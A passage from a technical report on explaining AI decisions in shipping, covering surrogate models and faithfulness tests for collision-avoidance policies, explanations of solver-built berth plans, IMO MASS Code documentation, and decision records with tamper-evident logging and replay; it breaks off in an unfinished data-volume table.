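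Their own method is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy and runs alongside it. The policy they imitated docks a small vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, using nine inputs and five thruster controls. The policy does not account for the COLREGs, so the work is relevant to collision avoidance only as a test of the method. The surrogate is a linear model tree, which sorts each situation through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance to the berth is below some value, until it reaches a "leaf" with a linear formula for the controls. An input's importance is its coefficient in that formula times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products.

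The first tree had 681 leaves, and its controls differed from the policy's by 8 to 9 per cent of their range on average. When the tree steered the vessel, it failed about 3 per cent more often than the policy. The two differed most in episodes where the policy failed. This is awkward because an investigator would ask about those episodes, though Gjærum and colleagues suggest using a large difference as an alarm.

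Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) built a better tree in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* by fixing the order in which it could split on position, obstacles and speed. With 312 leaves, the tree came within about 2 per cent of the policy's controls, but it still steered less well. Its explanations use only the formula in the leaf, not the splits that led there, so a leaf whose formula is a constant gives no explanation. The researchers also designed a display for operators that groups the inputs under distance, speed, obstacles and heading, but they did not test it with operators.

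A tree of 312 leaves is still too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Jeon, Kim and colleagues, in *Development of Explainable Ai Models Through Behavior Tree Transformation*, propose converting a learned collision-avoidance policy into a behaviour tree, a chart of conditions and actions that robot engineers already use. The reasons given by any such copy may differ from the policy's if the copy is not as good as the policy. If it is as good, it would be better to let the copy steer, as Gjærum and colleagues point out about their own trees, because its explanations would then be correct by construction.

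### Testing for faithfulness

An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without giving the real reason. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction for citations in AI-written text and notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of faithfulness. The officers in the study by Jose and colleagues could judge only plausibility from what was on the screen.

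*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a testable definition of a faithful explanation. An explanation is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes the input. The input changes must be of a kind that occurred in training, which rules out impossible encounters like the one with the 40-minute TCPA.

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test an explanation by removing the inputs it marks as critical and checking that performance drops sharply, then removing the others and checking that performance hardly changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of game-playing policies by asking a language model to read an explanation and predict what the policy will do in an unseen situation. A maritime version could ask officers to make the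 same kind of prediction.

Results from other fields give little reason to assume that explanations are faithful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated modestly (about 0.26) with the size of a feature's effect and hardly at all with its direction. On a bridge, an explanation of that quality might identify the ship that influenced the manoeuvre but not whether it favoured a turn to port or to starboard. *xSRL* (2024) explains learned agents by separating risk from progress on the task, much as Yoshioka and Hashimoto do. Its explanations scored at most 63.4 per cent on a measure of agreement with the agent's actions, and the score for the same agent fell to 42.8 per cent when an adversary interfered.

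A scoring planner is much easier to test, because an engineer can delete one term from the score and run the planner again. In the table above, deleting the COLREGs penalty gives both turns a score of 15, so the rule was the reason for preferring starboard. Deleting the speed penalty gives slowing down a score of 3, and the planner would then choose it, so that penalty was the reason for not slowing down.

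The comparison with holding course does not pass as clearly, because the explanation it produces is true but incomplete. The largest gap is in collision risk, 100 for holding course against 5 for the turn, so the screen would show that the turn avoids a collision. But without the collision-risk cost, the turn still beats holding course by 10 to 40 because of the COLREGs penalty. Either cost was enough to justify the turn, so a supplier could complete the explanation by showing every cost that would have been sufficient alone.

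The planner's costs do well in these tests because they are the numbers the planner compares. Attention weights affect the output less directly. In Yoshioka and Hashimoto's system, they only set how much each ship's data counts in an average, which another network turns into a rudder angle, so a ship with a large weight may have little effect on the rudder. If there is only one other ship, as in the crossing encounter, its weight is 1 whatever it does.

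The danger value has a different weakness. It comes from the critic, which trains the actor but takes no part in steering afterwards, so switching the critic off mid-encounter would not change how the rudder moves. The danger values may still describe well what the actor learned, but this needs checking.

An engineer can check this explanation by deleting one ship from the input and seeing how the rudder angle changes. The network accepts any number of ships, and its training included encounters with none and with six, so the deletion does not create a situation outside its training. If the rudder angle changes most when the ship with the highest intention value is removed, that supports the explanation. Yoshioka and Hashimoto report no such test, and a certifier could reasonably ask for one. The same method could supply the explanation itself, such as "without the ship to starboard, the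 system would hold its course", which the software can verify by running the policy again.

### What a faithful explanation leaves out

A planner's explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead, because the tests don't check the planner's input. Suppose the tracker reports the crossing ship's speed as 12 knots when it is really 9. The system proposes the starboard turn, and its explanation accurately reports the calculated passing distance of 1.1 miles, but the real distance would be about 0.8 miles. The costs would not reveal the error, since they all depend on the same wrong speed.

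Jose and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their planner perfect knowledge of the other ships' positions. This was reasonable for a first study, but it meant that the officers never saw an explanation based on bad data. Real sensors are noisy. Lee et al. (2024), in *Robust decision making for the reactive collision avoidance of autonomous ships*, trained a policy that receives an estimate of the sensor noise along with the measurements, so it can account for the noise when steering. An explanation could use the same estimate, for example "Passes 1.1 miles astern, or 0.8 if the other ship is 3 knots slower." The added clause makes the explanation longer, but it lets the supervisor know to check the other ship's speed.

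The planner also has to predict what the other ship will do. In the officers' study every other ship kept going in a straight line, and the passing distances in the crossing encounter rest on the same assumption. If the other ship turns as well, the reason on the screen may be out of date within a minute. The explanation can also only compare candidates that the planner generated, using weights set in advance. It can show that a breach of Rule 15 added a penalty of 40 units, but the justification for that figure has to come from the design documents.

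Showing the tracked ships next to the explanation, as Jose and colleagues' display does, helps a supervisor check some of the system's data. A supervisor who sees "12 knots" in the list can compare it with the radar or with the ship's own AIS broadcast. The display does not help with a ship that the tracker has missed altogether, which the supervisor will find only by looking somewhere other than the system's screen.

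## How a berth allocation can be explained

A berth plan usually comes from a solver, a program that searches for the best plan under a written set of rules. This makes the plan easier to explain than most manoeuvres at sea, since someone can change a rule, run the solver again and see how the plan changes. But explaining one ship's place is still difficult because it depends on all the others. A ship may have to wait at anchor, for example, because of another that has not yet arrived.

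### The plan as an optimisation

*The collaborative berth allocation problem with row-generation algorithms for stable cost allocations* (Lyu, Lalla-Ruiz and Schulte, 2025) represents a berth plan as a chart with the quay along one axis and time along the other. Each ship is a rectangle that covers the stretch of quay it occupies and the hours it stays, and the rectangles may not overlap.

A simpler version divides the quay into fixed berths that hold one ship each. Ship i has an arrival time aᵢ, a handling time hᵢ (for loading and unloading), a length lᵢ and a draught dᵢ, the depth of its hull below the waterline. The solver picks a berth and a starting time sᵢ for every ship so as to

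minimise Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢ)

This is the total waiting time, with each ship's wait multiplied by a priority weight wᵢ. The plan also has to satisfy several constraints:

- Each ship gets exactly one berth and starts no earlier than it arrives: sᵢ ≥ aᵢ.
- If ships i and j share a berth, one finishes before the other starts: sᵢ + hᵢ ≤ sⱼ or sⱼ + hⱼ ≤ sᵢ.
- The berth is at least lᵢ long.
- Throughout the stay, the water is at least dᵢ + cᵢ deep, where cᵢ is the under-keel clearance, the depth of water that has to remain beneath the hull.

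*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Dynamic Berth Allocation Problem* (March Moya, Schulte and colleagues, 2027) uses a similar model without the length and depth limits. It adds handling time to the objective, because the same ship can take longer at one berth than at another. Handling time also depends on how many cranes work on the ship. *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment* (2026) treats berths and cranes as one problem because putting more cranes on one ship frees its berth sooner for the next.

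Learned predictions enter the berth plan through aᵢ and hᵢ, which are only forecasts when the solver runs. At Incheon in South Korea, an AI system cut the average error in predicted arrival times at the port's lock from 18.8 minutes to 4.5 in a five-month trial, according to PortNews' *Incheon port cuts vessel arrival forecast errors by 76% using AI*. Explaining a forecast is a separate task from explaining the plan built on it. Jo, Jung and Kweon, for example, applied explainable AI to the share of ships that wait too long at the port of Ulsan. Their method is meant to identify what drives congestion, but a captain could not use it to find out why another ship went first.

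### Two ships and one berth

Suppose a terminal has one free berth. Ship A arrives at 08:00 and needs six hours, and ship B arrives at 09:00 and needs two. Both have a weight of 1, and changing ships takes no time.

| Order | Ship A at the berth | Ship B at the berth | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 08:00–14:00 | 14:00–16:00, after waiting 5 hours | 5 hours |
| B first | 11:00–17:00, after waiting 3 hours | 09:00–11:00 | 3 hours |

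The solver puts B first, so A waits even though it arrives earlier. For the first hour, A's captain can see an empty berth, which looks like a mistake. The plan also finishes an hour later than it would with A first. If the terminal's goal were to finish both ships as soon as possible, A would go first, so the explanation has to include the goal.

Now suppose that ship A is deeply laden and can reach the berth only when the tide is high enough, which is until 10:00 and again from 20:00. It leaves lighter, so it can depart at any time. Serving B first would now make A wait 12 hours, so the solver puts A first, at a cost of five.

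Each captain needs a short message that gives a time and the reason for it.

| Case | To the captain of ship A | To the captain of ship B |
|---|---|---|
| No tidal limit | "You berth at 11:00. We are keeping the berth for a ship that arrives at 09:00 and needs two hours. Our aim is the least total waiting, and taking you first would make that ship wait five hours to save you three." | "You berth at 09:00, on arrival. Another ship needs the berth at 11:00, so please be ready to leave by then." |
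| A can enter only until 10:00 | "You berth at 08:00. After 10:00 the water will be too shallow for your draught." | "You berth at 14:00. The ship ahead of you has to come in before 10:00 because of the tide, and it needs six hours. We will hold the berth for you, so you need not arrive earlier." |

### Finding the reason in a schedule

Listing the binding constraints, the ones with no room to spare in the chosen plan, does not produce such a message in the tidal case. Ship A berths two hours before its window closes, so the tidal limit is not binding and would not be listed. The list would show only that A cannot berth before it arrives and that B cannot berth until A leaves, which does not explain why A berths first.

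A more reliable way to explain a berth allocation is to delete a constraint and run the solver again. For example, if removing the tidal limit reverses the order of the ships, the limit was the reason for the original order. An engineer can test a collision-avoidance planner's penalties in the same way, but berth planning leaves hours to run the test.

If a captain asks for something impossible, the software can look for a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which cannot all be met together but could be if any one were removed. Suppose B's captain asks to go first in the tidal case, and the terminal has to serve both ships before the evening. The request then conflicts with four facts: B arrives at 09:00, B needs two hours, the berth holds one ship, and A has to enter by 10:00. Dropping any one of these would make the request possible.

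Such a set is useful because it points to remedies. The terminal cannot change the tide, but it might double the cranes on B and finish it in one hour. B would then leave at 10:00, as A arrived, and total waiting would fall from five hours to two. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) aims to find the smallest change of this kind that would make the user's request possible. If the request is possible but leads to a worse schedule, the answer can be how much worse the schedule would be.

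To find how much the request would lengthen the total wait, the software adds it to the model as a constraint and solves again. In the case without a tidal limit, putting A first adds two hours to the total, and B waits the full five hours. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses this approach to answer contrastive questions about plans in general. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (2018) offers a narrower check that identifies the assignments that make a schedule infeasible or inefficient, including pairs that would be better exchanged. Its output can fill fixed sentence templates.

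The calculated cost of an alternative is only as reliable as the solver's search. In tests by March Moya and colleagues with 30 ships and five berths, a commercial solver reached its half-hour time limit every time without proving that it had found the best plan. A captain's request could therefore cost less than the plan it challenges. The terminal should then adopt the request, or at least stop describing its own plan as optimal.

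Sometimes an allocation depends on a forecast. *CF-OPT* (2024) explains decisions by searching for a change in the input data that would make an alternative at least as good as the chosen option. In the two-ship case without a tidal limit, A should go first if B needs more than four hours or arrives after 10:00. A's captain can check these conditions, and the terminal can use them to decide when to reconsider. If a learned model makes the forecast, a naive search finds adversarial examples, which are odd changes to the data that fool the model but correspond to no real ship.

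March Moya and colleagues replace the solver with a learned policy, which assigns ships one at a time and can leave a berth empty for a ship still on its way. On six test cases, its plans cost between 0 and 13 per cent more than the solver's best. Comparing the cost of the policy's plan with that of an alternative can still justify the plan, but it does not show why the policy chose it.

### What ports have reported

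Two Chinese container terminals have described their systems in detail. *SGICT Builds an Optimization-Based System for Daily Berth Planning* (Ding, Jia and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in Shanghai that cut the time for drawing up the daily plan from four hours to less than one. In simulations, the system's plans handled two more ships a day than manual plans, with the same lateness for deep-sea ships and better service for small ships.

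The Shanghai software works in three phases, first choosing each ship's time and stretch of quay to reduce late departures, then evening out the use of cranes, and finally setting the exact position to shorten the distance to the ship's containers in the yard. An explanation of a decision has to draw on the phase that produced it. For example, a ship may berth at noon because of the tide, but lie 50 metres further along the quay than its captain expected so that it is closer to its containers. If there are too few cranes, the software also relaxes some of its crane rules, and an explanation should name any rule it relaxed.

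The evidence is better for the Xiamen system, which has been in use since late 2021. Zhen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Programming-Driven Daily Berth Planning in Xiamen Port*, report that average waiting fell by 15 per cent to about 2.9 hours in 2022, although demand for berths rose by nearly 20 per cent. A typhoon and maintenance work had disrupted the terminal in the summer of 2021, so some of the improvement may be recovery. But the researchers also compared the software's plans with manual ones on selected days, and weighted waiting time was about 15.5 per cent lower with the software. Planning now takes about 15 minutes instead of at least two hours.

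Neither project set out to explain plans to shipping lines. In Xiamen, the closest feature is an error message that the software displays when someone manually drags a ship to another place on the chart and the move breaks a rule. This is a basic constraint explanation, and a terminal could also show the message to a shipping line whose request it turns down.

An AI system that began operating at Qingdao in November 2025 produces a plan within seconds and sends instructions directly to port equipment. People's Daily's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* gives its "berthing accuracy" as about 80 per cent but does not define the term. If it means that staff change one plan in five, the reasons for those changes would be more useful to other ports than the percentage.

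### Safety limits and customer priorities

Some constraints exist to prevent accidents. Xiamen's only approach channel is 11.6 metres deep, not counting the tide. A ship that draws 12 metres and needs 1.2 metres beneath its keel can use it only with at least 1.6 metres of tide. The ship also needs enough water at the quay for its whole stay, or it may ground when the tide falls. The Xiamen model includes the bollards that hold the mooring lines and the fenders that cushion the hull. In the model, the channel is also closed to all other traffic when the very largest ships pass. In Shanghai, the pilot station limits how many ships may use the channel at once, partly because it has few pilot ships. A plan should allow for a shortage of tugs in the same way.

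Other limits are unwritten. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a ship with hazardous cargo that should not berth next to certain other ships. In Arab News' *How AI could ease congestion at Saudi ports*, Park argues that critical safety requirements should be fixed constraints. Park is right, because a solver that can reduce clearance to shorten waiting time will do so whenever the queue is long enough. The same concern affects what an explanation should contain. A message saying that half a metre less clearance would have saved six hours is accurate, but it invites pressure on whoever sets the clearance.

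Better information could ease crowding at anchor, which is a safety problem. *“Sail Fast, Then Wait” in First-come, First-served Port Queues* (Kitadai, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) models ships that choose when to arrive at a port that serves them in order of arrival. If no ship knows how early the others could arrive, the only equilibrium in which all ships follow the same strategy is for everyone to sail as fast as possible and then wait. If ships do know this, one can slow down without losing its place as long as no ship behind could overtake it. Tracking data from Port Hedland in Australia suggest that most of the room to slow down is in a subset of voyages.

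A port that allocates berths with a solver would also have to guarantee the slot, because Ship B's captain can safely slow down to arrive at 14:00 only if the solver will not reassign the berth in the meantime. Some contracts count delay compensation from when a ship drops anchor, so its owner may prefer an early arrival whatever the terminal tells the ship.

Choosing the weights wᵢ is mostly a question of fairness. In the two-ship case without a tidal limit, A goes first if its weight is more than five-thirds of B's. Xiamen's operators give higher weights to large ships with more cargo, but the weights can change based on staff judgement or the authorities' wishes. In Shanghai, VIP customers' ships usually have priority. Lin, Pu and Bai's *On the Efficiency Impacts of Berthing Priority Provision* observes that a growing number of ports offer priority to attract carriers. Lloyd's List's *Terminal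 ties ease congestion delays* reports that a carrier with a stake in a terminal can get to the front of the queue.

Selling priority is not necessarily wrong, but a line that waits because of it should not be told that the tide caused the delay. The terminal can run the solver again with equal weights and tell the line whether its place would have changed. This would not reveal the weights directly, although a line that asked often enough could estimate them. Secrecy is limited anyway, because a terminal's priorities can be learned from past berth schedules reconstructed from AIS records, as Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Temporal-IRL*.

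Equal weights do not guarantee fairness either. Suppose a third ship that needs two hours arrives at 11:00, just as A is about to berth. Letting the new ship in first makes A wait two more hours, while letting A in first would make the new ship wait six, so a solver that replans at that moment delays A again. A could spend all day at anchor behind a series of short visits, even though the explanation for each delay would be true. A maximum wait for any ship would prevent this.

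First come, first served avoids most of these arguments, and any captain can check it. But in the six test cases of March Moya and colleagues, its plans cost 71 to 289 per cent more than the solver's best plans. The cases were randomly generated, so the increase might be smaller at a real port. Even so, few terminals would accept an increase that large for a rule that is easy to explain.

### Approval and manual planning

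Mandatory human approval suits berth planning better than collision avoidance because staff can spend a few minutes reading the reasons for an allocation without delaying anyone. Shanghai's planning staff finish the daily plan by 14:00 on the day before it takes effect, and the pilot station then checks it for safety. In Xiamen, planners and managers revise the software's plan before issuing it.

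The approver cannot check that a plan is the best one, because even 20 ships can queue in about 2.4 quintillion orders. But someone with experience can spot a hazardous cargo in the wrong place or an arrival time that no ship could meet. The approver should concentrate on such errors and on ships that wait unusually long. This requires trying out changes as well as reading about them. *Abandoning the Spherical Container Terminal* (Bruggeling, 2011) presents a prototype built to let planning staff explore alternatives and their consequences. In a small workshop, employees of a consultancy seemed to do better with it than with a spreadsheet.

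At a port that replans many times a day, it would be enough for a person to approve the daily plan and any later change that alters the order of ships, moves a promised berthing time or affects a safety limit. Someone asked to approve every update would soon approve them without reading.

Human decisions need explaining too. When too many ships are waiting, the Shanghai software cannot produce a plan until a person chooses which ones to leave out. A shipping line is especially likely to dispute that choice. The solver contains no reason for it, so the person who makes it should write down why.

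Manual planning is a realistic fallback because a ship without a berth can usually stay safely at anchor, and terminals planned by hand for decades. But terminals may lose the skill. At Xiamen, three experienced people used to be needed to draw up the plan, and now one part-time planner checks and monitors it. Training a replacement to a basic standard takes one to two years. A terminal that relies on this fallback needs to keep enough trained people and have them occasionally plan a real day by hand.

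During an outage of a few hours, a terminal can simply keep to the last approved plan and take new ships in order of arrival, while staff check depth, cargo and channel limits by hand. Ships would wait longer than under an optimised plan, but captains would understand why.

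## Design documents and decision records

A manoeuvre at sea is over in minutes, so anyone who questions it later depends on the design documents written before the voyage and the decision records the system stored during it. By contrast, a shipping line can dispute a berth plan while its ship is still at anchor.

### Documents written before the voyage

Under the MASS Code, the submitter develops a set of design documents during the approval process. IMO treats one of them, the concept of operations, as the basis for every step. It describes the ship, its autonomous and remote functions, and the role of people. After a disputed manoeuvre, a reader can use each document to answer a different question. The right-hand column gives invented entries relevant to the crossing encounter.

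| Document | Question for a later reader | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | What was the ship meant to do, and with whose help? | In open water, the system proposes manoeuvres and a remote operator approves them |
| Operational envelope | Was the ship within its limits? | Visibility over 2 miles, waves under 3 metres, at most 10 ships within 6 miles |
| Task allocation summary | Whose job was it? | The system detects and proposes; the operator answers within 60 seconds |
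| Risk assessment | Had anyone foreseen this? | The tracker may misjudge a ship's speed, so radar and AIS have to agree |
| Verification and validation plan | How did anyone plan to test it? | 500 simulated crossings, some with late or contradictory AIS messages, then trials at sea |

The operational envelope is only useful in a later review if its limits are measurable. For example, a minimum visibility in miles, unlike "good visibility", can be logged beside the ship's own reading and compared with it. IMO also recommends that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, and the result is worth storing with every decision.

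The task allocation summary covers normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should let the flag state evaluate the operators' expected workload and "cognitive support". That makes it a natural place to record which explanations the supervisor will get and when, since the Code has no separate document for this.

The verification and validation plan should cover wrong and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, and the system's reaction to faults. Test reports should link each result to the plan and the design documents, so readers can trace a claim about the planner to the test that supports it.

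The ship carries only some of these documents. The record attached to its safety certificate contains a description of the concept of operations, the task allocation summary, a list of deviations from existing rules and the approved remote operations centres. An investigator who wants the risk assessment or the test plan would probably have to ask the flag state or the submitter. The form for the record also lists the ship's key systems but has no separate field for their software versions.

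That omission matters because documents go out of date. IMO recommends re-evaluating the concept of operations after any software change, and repeating the affected part of the risk assessment if the concept changes. But an update that alters one penalty in the planner could change how the ship turns without changing the text of the concept of operations. With little effort, a protocol can require each document to list the software versions it covers and each decision record to include the version that ran.

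### What the Code recommends recording

Under the data logging provisions in paragraph II/9.10 of the Code, systems should support the analysis of performance, failures and incidents, and should keep their data electronically for a set period of at least 30 days. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives much shorter periods for other vehicles, typically 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's flight data recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's. A 30-second recorder on own ship would miss the whole decision in the crossing encounter, because 30 seconds before a collision it would already be too late to turn.

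A 30-day retention period is enough when everybody knows immediately about an accident, but it is too short for an auditor comparing a year of encounters or for a near miss that another ship reports two months later. Thirty days is the minimum, so a flag state or an owner can choose a longer period.

There should be means to protect data on board during an incident and to retrieve them afterwards. The flag state and marine investigation authorities should get the logged data on request. These measures do not cover the software that produced the data, which an investigator may also need.

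The most important provision for explainability is II/9.10.4, which recommends logging enough detail to reconstruct everything the ship did. The log should also cover any remote control or "automated decision-making processes". The more natural reading is that it should include the information the planner had and what it compared, because a list of outputs does not record a process. A supplier could still argue that outputs such as "10:42, proposed course 030" are enough. If the more natural reading is right, the Code recommends keeping the material needed to explain each decision, though it does not clearly recommend giving an explanation at the time.

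Under paragraph III/18.2.2, a remote operations centre should also have facilities to retain the data it uses, produces, sends or receives in reliable and tamper-proof storage. This shore copy survives if the ship sinks. Comparing it with the ship's copy may also reveal delays. If the ship sent a proposal at 10:42:05 and the centre received it at 10:42:40, the supervisor lost 35 seconds to the connection. A MASS supervised entirely from its own bridge has no such centre, so it would not have a shore copy under this paragraph.

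The Code does not specify how to make storage tamper-proof. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for robots in which every record carries the time and a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. This non-cryptographic checksum can reveal accidental damage but not a careful forgery, because a forger can recalculate it. A stronger design puts a cryptographic code for each record into the next one and sends each code ashore as it is created. If someone then changed an old record on the ship, its code would no longer match the one in the next record or the copy ashore. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) mentions a blockchain-inspired recorder for cars with a similar purpose.

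The robot standard's rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder also suits ships well, because a fault in the recorder then cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues note that a robot answering "Why did you just do that?" from its own recorder would break this rule. On a ship, the planner can avoid this by sending each explanation to the screen and the recorder separately.

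### What a voyage data recorder captures

The last provision of II/9.10 applies the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, a ship's black boxes, to all MASS. For conventional cargo ships, those rules start at 3,000 gross tonnage, according to Danelec's *Voyage Data Recorder regulations and performance standards*. The Code starts at 500, so an autonomous cargo ship between 500 and 3,000 gross tonnage should carry a recorder that SOLAS does not require on a conventional ship of the same size.

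IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) lists what the recorder stores, including time, position, speed, heading, sound from the bridge and the VHF radio, the radar and electronic chart displays, all AIS data, alarms, and orders to the rudder and engines with the response to each. A long-term store inside the ship keeps at least 30 days of data. Two protected capsules, one fixed to the ship and one that floats free if the ship sinks, each keep at least the last 48 hours.

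In the crossing encounter, an investigator could see the other ship on the radar, the autopilot's setting change to 030 degrees and the rudder respond. The recorder would not show that the planner had also evaluated slowing down, or why it had rejected that option.

The gap is wider for learned software. The recorder should store the version number of each sensor and of the chart data, but no item on the list covers the version of the software that chooses the manoeuvre. A supplier can change a learned policy completely by replacing one file of network weights, without changing the recorder's list of sensors. The recorded items include a copy of the radar display, possibly compressed, but not the echoes that the tracker worked from. They do not include camera video.

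The standard is also written for ships with people on the bridge. If the ship loses power, the recorder runs for two more hours on its own battery but records only bridge sound. On a ship without a crew, it would record only an empty bridge, and data from any navigation system still running on backup power would be more useful.

IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2021) changed the requirements for the float-free capsule but not the list of recorded items. The 2012 standard allows extra items as long as they do not compromise the required ones, so a supplier can already store decision records in the same capsules.

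Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2023) adapts the list to remote operation. It adds the control centre in charge, every handover, the images operators saw, their discussions, a general view of the control room, the commands they sent and the ship's response. It also suggests that owners keep a full history of operational data and give investigators free software to view it. After a casualty, the data should reach the flag state within 48 hours.

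These additions cover the human side well, but the list has no entry for the manoeuvres that the software rejected. The 2023 text is Version 7, and the Society of Maritime Industries' *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)* page now offers Version 9. The guide has no legal force, but several manufacturers report that clients require compliance with it in contract negotiations. A buyer could ask for decision records in the same way.

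### A decision record for the crossing

The following record covers the moment when the planner first proposes the turn. All its details are invented, including the penalties, which come from the earlier example. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:05 UTC by the ship's clock; the remote centre's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead |
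| Own ship | Heading 000°, 12.0 knots; autopilot set to 000° and 12 knots; planner's previous choice: no change |
| Sensor inputs | Radar sweep 88214, latest AIS message, camera frames from 10:42:04, and a hash of each; no sensor faults |
| Tracked ships | One ship: bearing 045°, range 4.2 nautical miles, course 270°, speed 12.0 knots; typical error 40 metres and 0.3 knots; sources: radar, AIS and camera |
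| Assessment | TCPA 15 minutes, CPA distance zero; crossing, own ship gives way |
| Software and models | Planner 4.2.1, tracker 3.0.7, settings file 19, camera network 12, and a hash of each; random seed 5521 |
| Candidates and total penalties | 30° to starboard: 15; slow to 6 knots: 33; 30° to port: 55; hold course and speed: 140; separate penalties attached |
| Chosen manoeuvre | Turn 30° to starboard and keep 12 knots |
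| Explanation shown | "Starboard, not port: a port turn would break Rule 15"; on the operator's main screen from 10:42:06 |
| Supervisor's response | Opened the camera view at 10:42:15; accepted at 10:42:31 |
| Action | Autopilot set to 030° at 10:42:32 |

Readers can use this record to make some checks without special software. The 27-second delay between the plan and the turn reduced the passing distance by about 60 metres. The separate penalties confirm that Rule 15 decided between the two turns. Storing these penalties should not be difficult, since Jose and colleagues already record the quantity behind each cost for every candidate, such as the CPA distance or the rule number.

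The robot standard also has an optional field for a decision and its reason, with the reason given in plain text. On its own, such a field would preserve whatever the system displayed, including a false reason, but the penalties beside it make it possible to check the reason.

The ship and the remote centre have separate clocks, so their recorded times may disagree. If the centre's clock ran half a minute slow, the supervisor would seem to have accepted the turn before the system proposed it. Dietrich and colleagues' work on uncertainty shows why separate ranges for TCPA and CPA distance are not enough. The full record should therefore store how the tracking errors in position and velocity vary together, which takes ten numbers for each ship.

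If the system explains a manoeuvre ahead of time, as Jose and colleagues' does, the record should include both the decision the system predicted and the one the planner made when the time came. If the other ship turns in between, the planner may drop a manoeuvre that the supervisor has already accepted.

The supervisor's field should have room for a short reason, at least when the supervisor declines a manoeuvre. Three of the four officers in the study by Jose and colleagues declined one because they wanted to talk to the other ships, and a field containing only the word "declined" would have omitted that reason.

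The record for a learned policy such as Yoshioka and Hashimoto's would contain the network's inputs, the rudder angle it output, the danger and attention values, and a hash of the network weights. It would not include a list of candidates, because the policy does not choose from one.

The software should store a short record, with the tracks and penalties, each time it plans. It can add the full record when its proposal changes or the supervisor acts. If it stored a record only when it proposed something, it would have no record of an encounter in which the planner wrongly held its course, which is the kind that most needs explaining.

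### Running the decision again

The software that comes with a voyage data recorder lets an investigator see what the instruments displayed. Replay goes further by running the logged software again on the logged inputs. If the software makes the same proposal, the investigator has reproduced the decision and can then change the inputs, for example by correcting the other ship's speed from 12 knots to 9, to see whether the proposal changes.

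To replay a decision, an engineer loads the same software, settings and network weights, restores what the program had in memory, and feeds in the inputs in their original order. The engineer then compares each output with the log. Changing an input makes sense only once the outputs match.

People can easily forget to record the program's memory. Two of the seven costs in Jose and colleagues' planner depend on the previous speed and course. Suppose own ship is already in a 30-degree turn. Keeping to it costs 15, while easing to 20 degrees costs 13 plus a flat 4 for changing course, so the planner keeps to 30 degrees. If a replay uses the same software and sensor data but lacks the previous course and assumes the ship was going straight, it adds 4 to both options and chooses 20 degrees, at a cost of 17 rather than 19.

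A replay is also limited if the log contains tracks but no sensor data, because an engineer can then rerun the planner but not the tracker. If the tracker missed a fishing boat, the boat will be missing from the replay too, and the planner will repeat its original decision. The match would show that the planner worked as designed, but not whether the boat was visible to the radar or the cameras.

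By the time an investigator asks to replay a decision, the supplier may have updated the ship's software twice. Rebuilding the old version can require old software libraries and sometimes old hardware. The safest course is to archive every release as a complete package that still runs, and to check it against the hash in the decision record. A supplier worried about trade secrets could run the replay on its own premises while the investigator watches, or leave a sealed copy with a third party.

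Timing can cause subtler differences between a replay and the original run. A planner uses whatever tracks are ready when it starts. If a radar update arrived a twentieth of a second too late in the original run but arrives in time during the replay, the two runs have different inputs. The log must therefore record both when each measurement was taken and when the message reached the software. If the planner searches until its time runs out, a replay on a faster computer will also examine more candidates.

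Some programs also use random numbers, for example to simulate what other ships might do. Storing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, usually makes the sequence repeatable. But processors that add numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which can change the rounding slightly. This hardly matters in the crossing encounter, where the best option scores 15 and the next best 33. If the two had scored 15.001 and 15.002, a rounding error could reverse the choice. An investigator should therefore check the gap between the top two scores before treating a mismatch as a sign of tampering or a fault.

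Even with better logging, a replay can show what the software would have decided at one moment, but not how the encounter would have ended. Suppose the engineer deletes the COLREGs penalty and slightly changes another penalty, so that the planner turns to port. From then on, the logged sensor data no longer fit, because they came from a ship that turned to starboard. The engineer can continue only in a simulator, where the other ship's response is a guess. A replay also cannot show what the supervisor would have done with a different screen.

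A flag state or buyer could ask the supplier to demonstrate a replay before approval, using ordinary sea trial logs and a computer other than the ship's, to help find anything missing from the logs early. Surveyors could ask for the same demonstration later.

Berth plans are easier to replay because the inputs are a few small files: the berths and depths, the priority weights, any manual changes, and the arrival forecasts as they stood when the solver ran. But a replay can still produce a different plan if the solver stops at a time limit, as the commercial solver did in March Moya and colleagues' tests, because a faster computer would search further in the same time. A terminal can avoid this by limiting the number of search steps instead, if its solver allows that.

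### Raw video or tracks

How much of this a ship can keep depends mainly on video. The estimate below assumes:

- 50 tracked ships, updated every second at 128 bytes each
- 100 candidates every five seconds, each with seven costs and its changes of course and speed
- one radar that turns every 2.5 seconds and produces 4.2 megabytes per turn
- eight high-definition cameras at 25 frames per second, which produce 5 megabits per second each after compression

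| Data | Per day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
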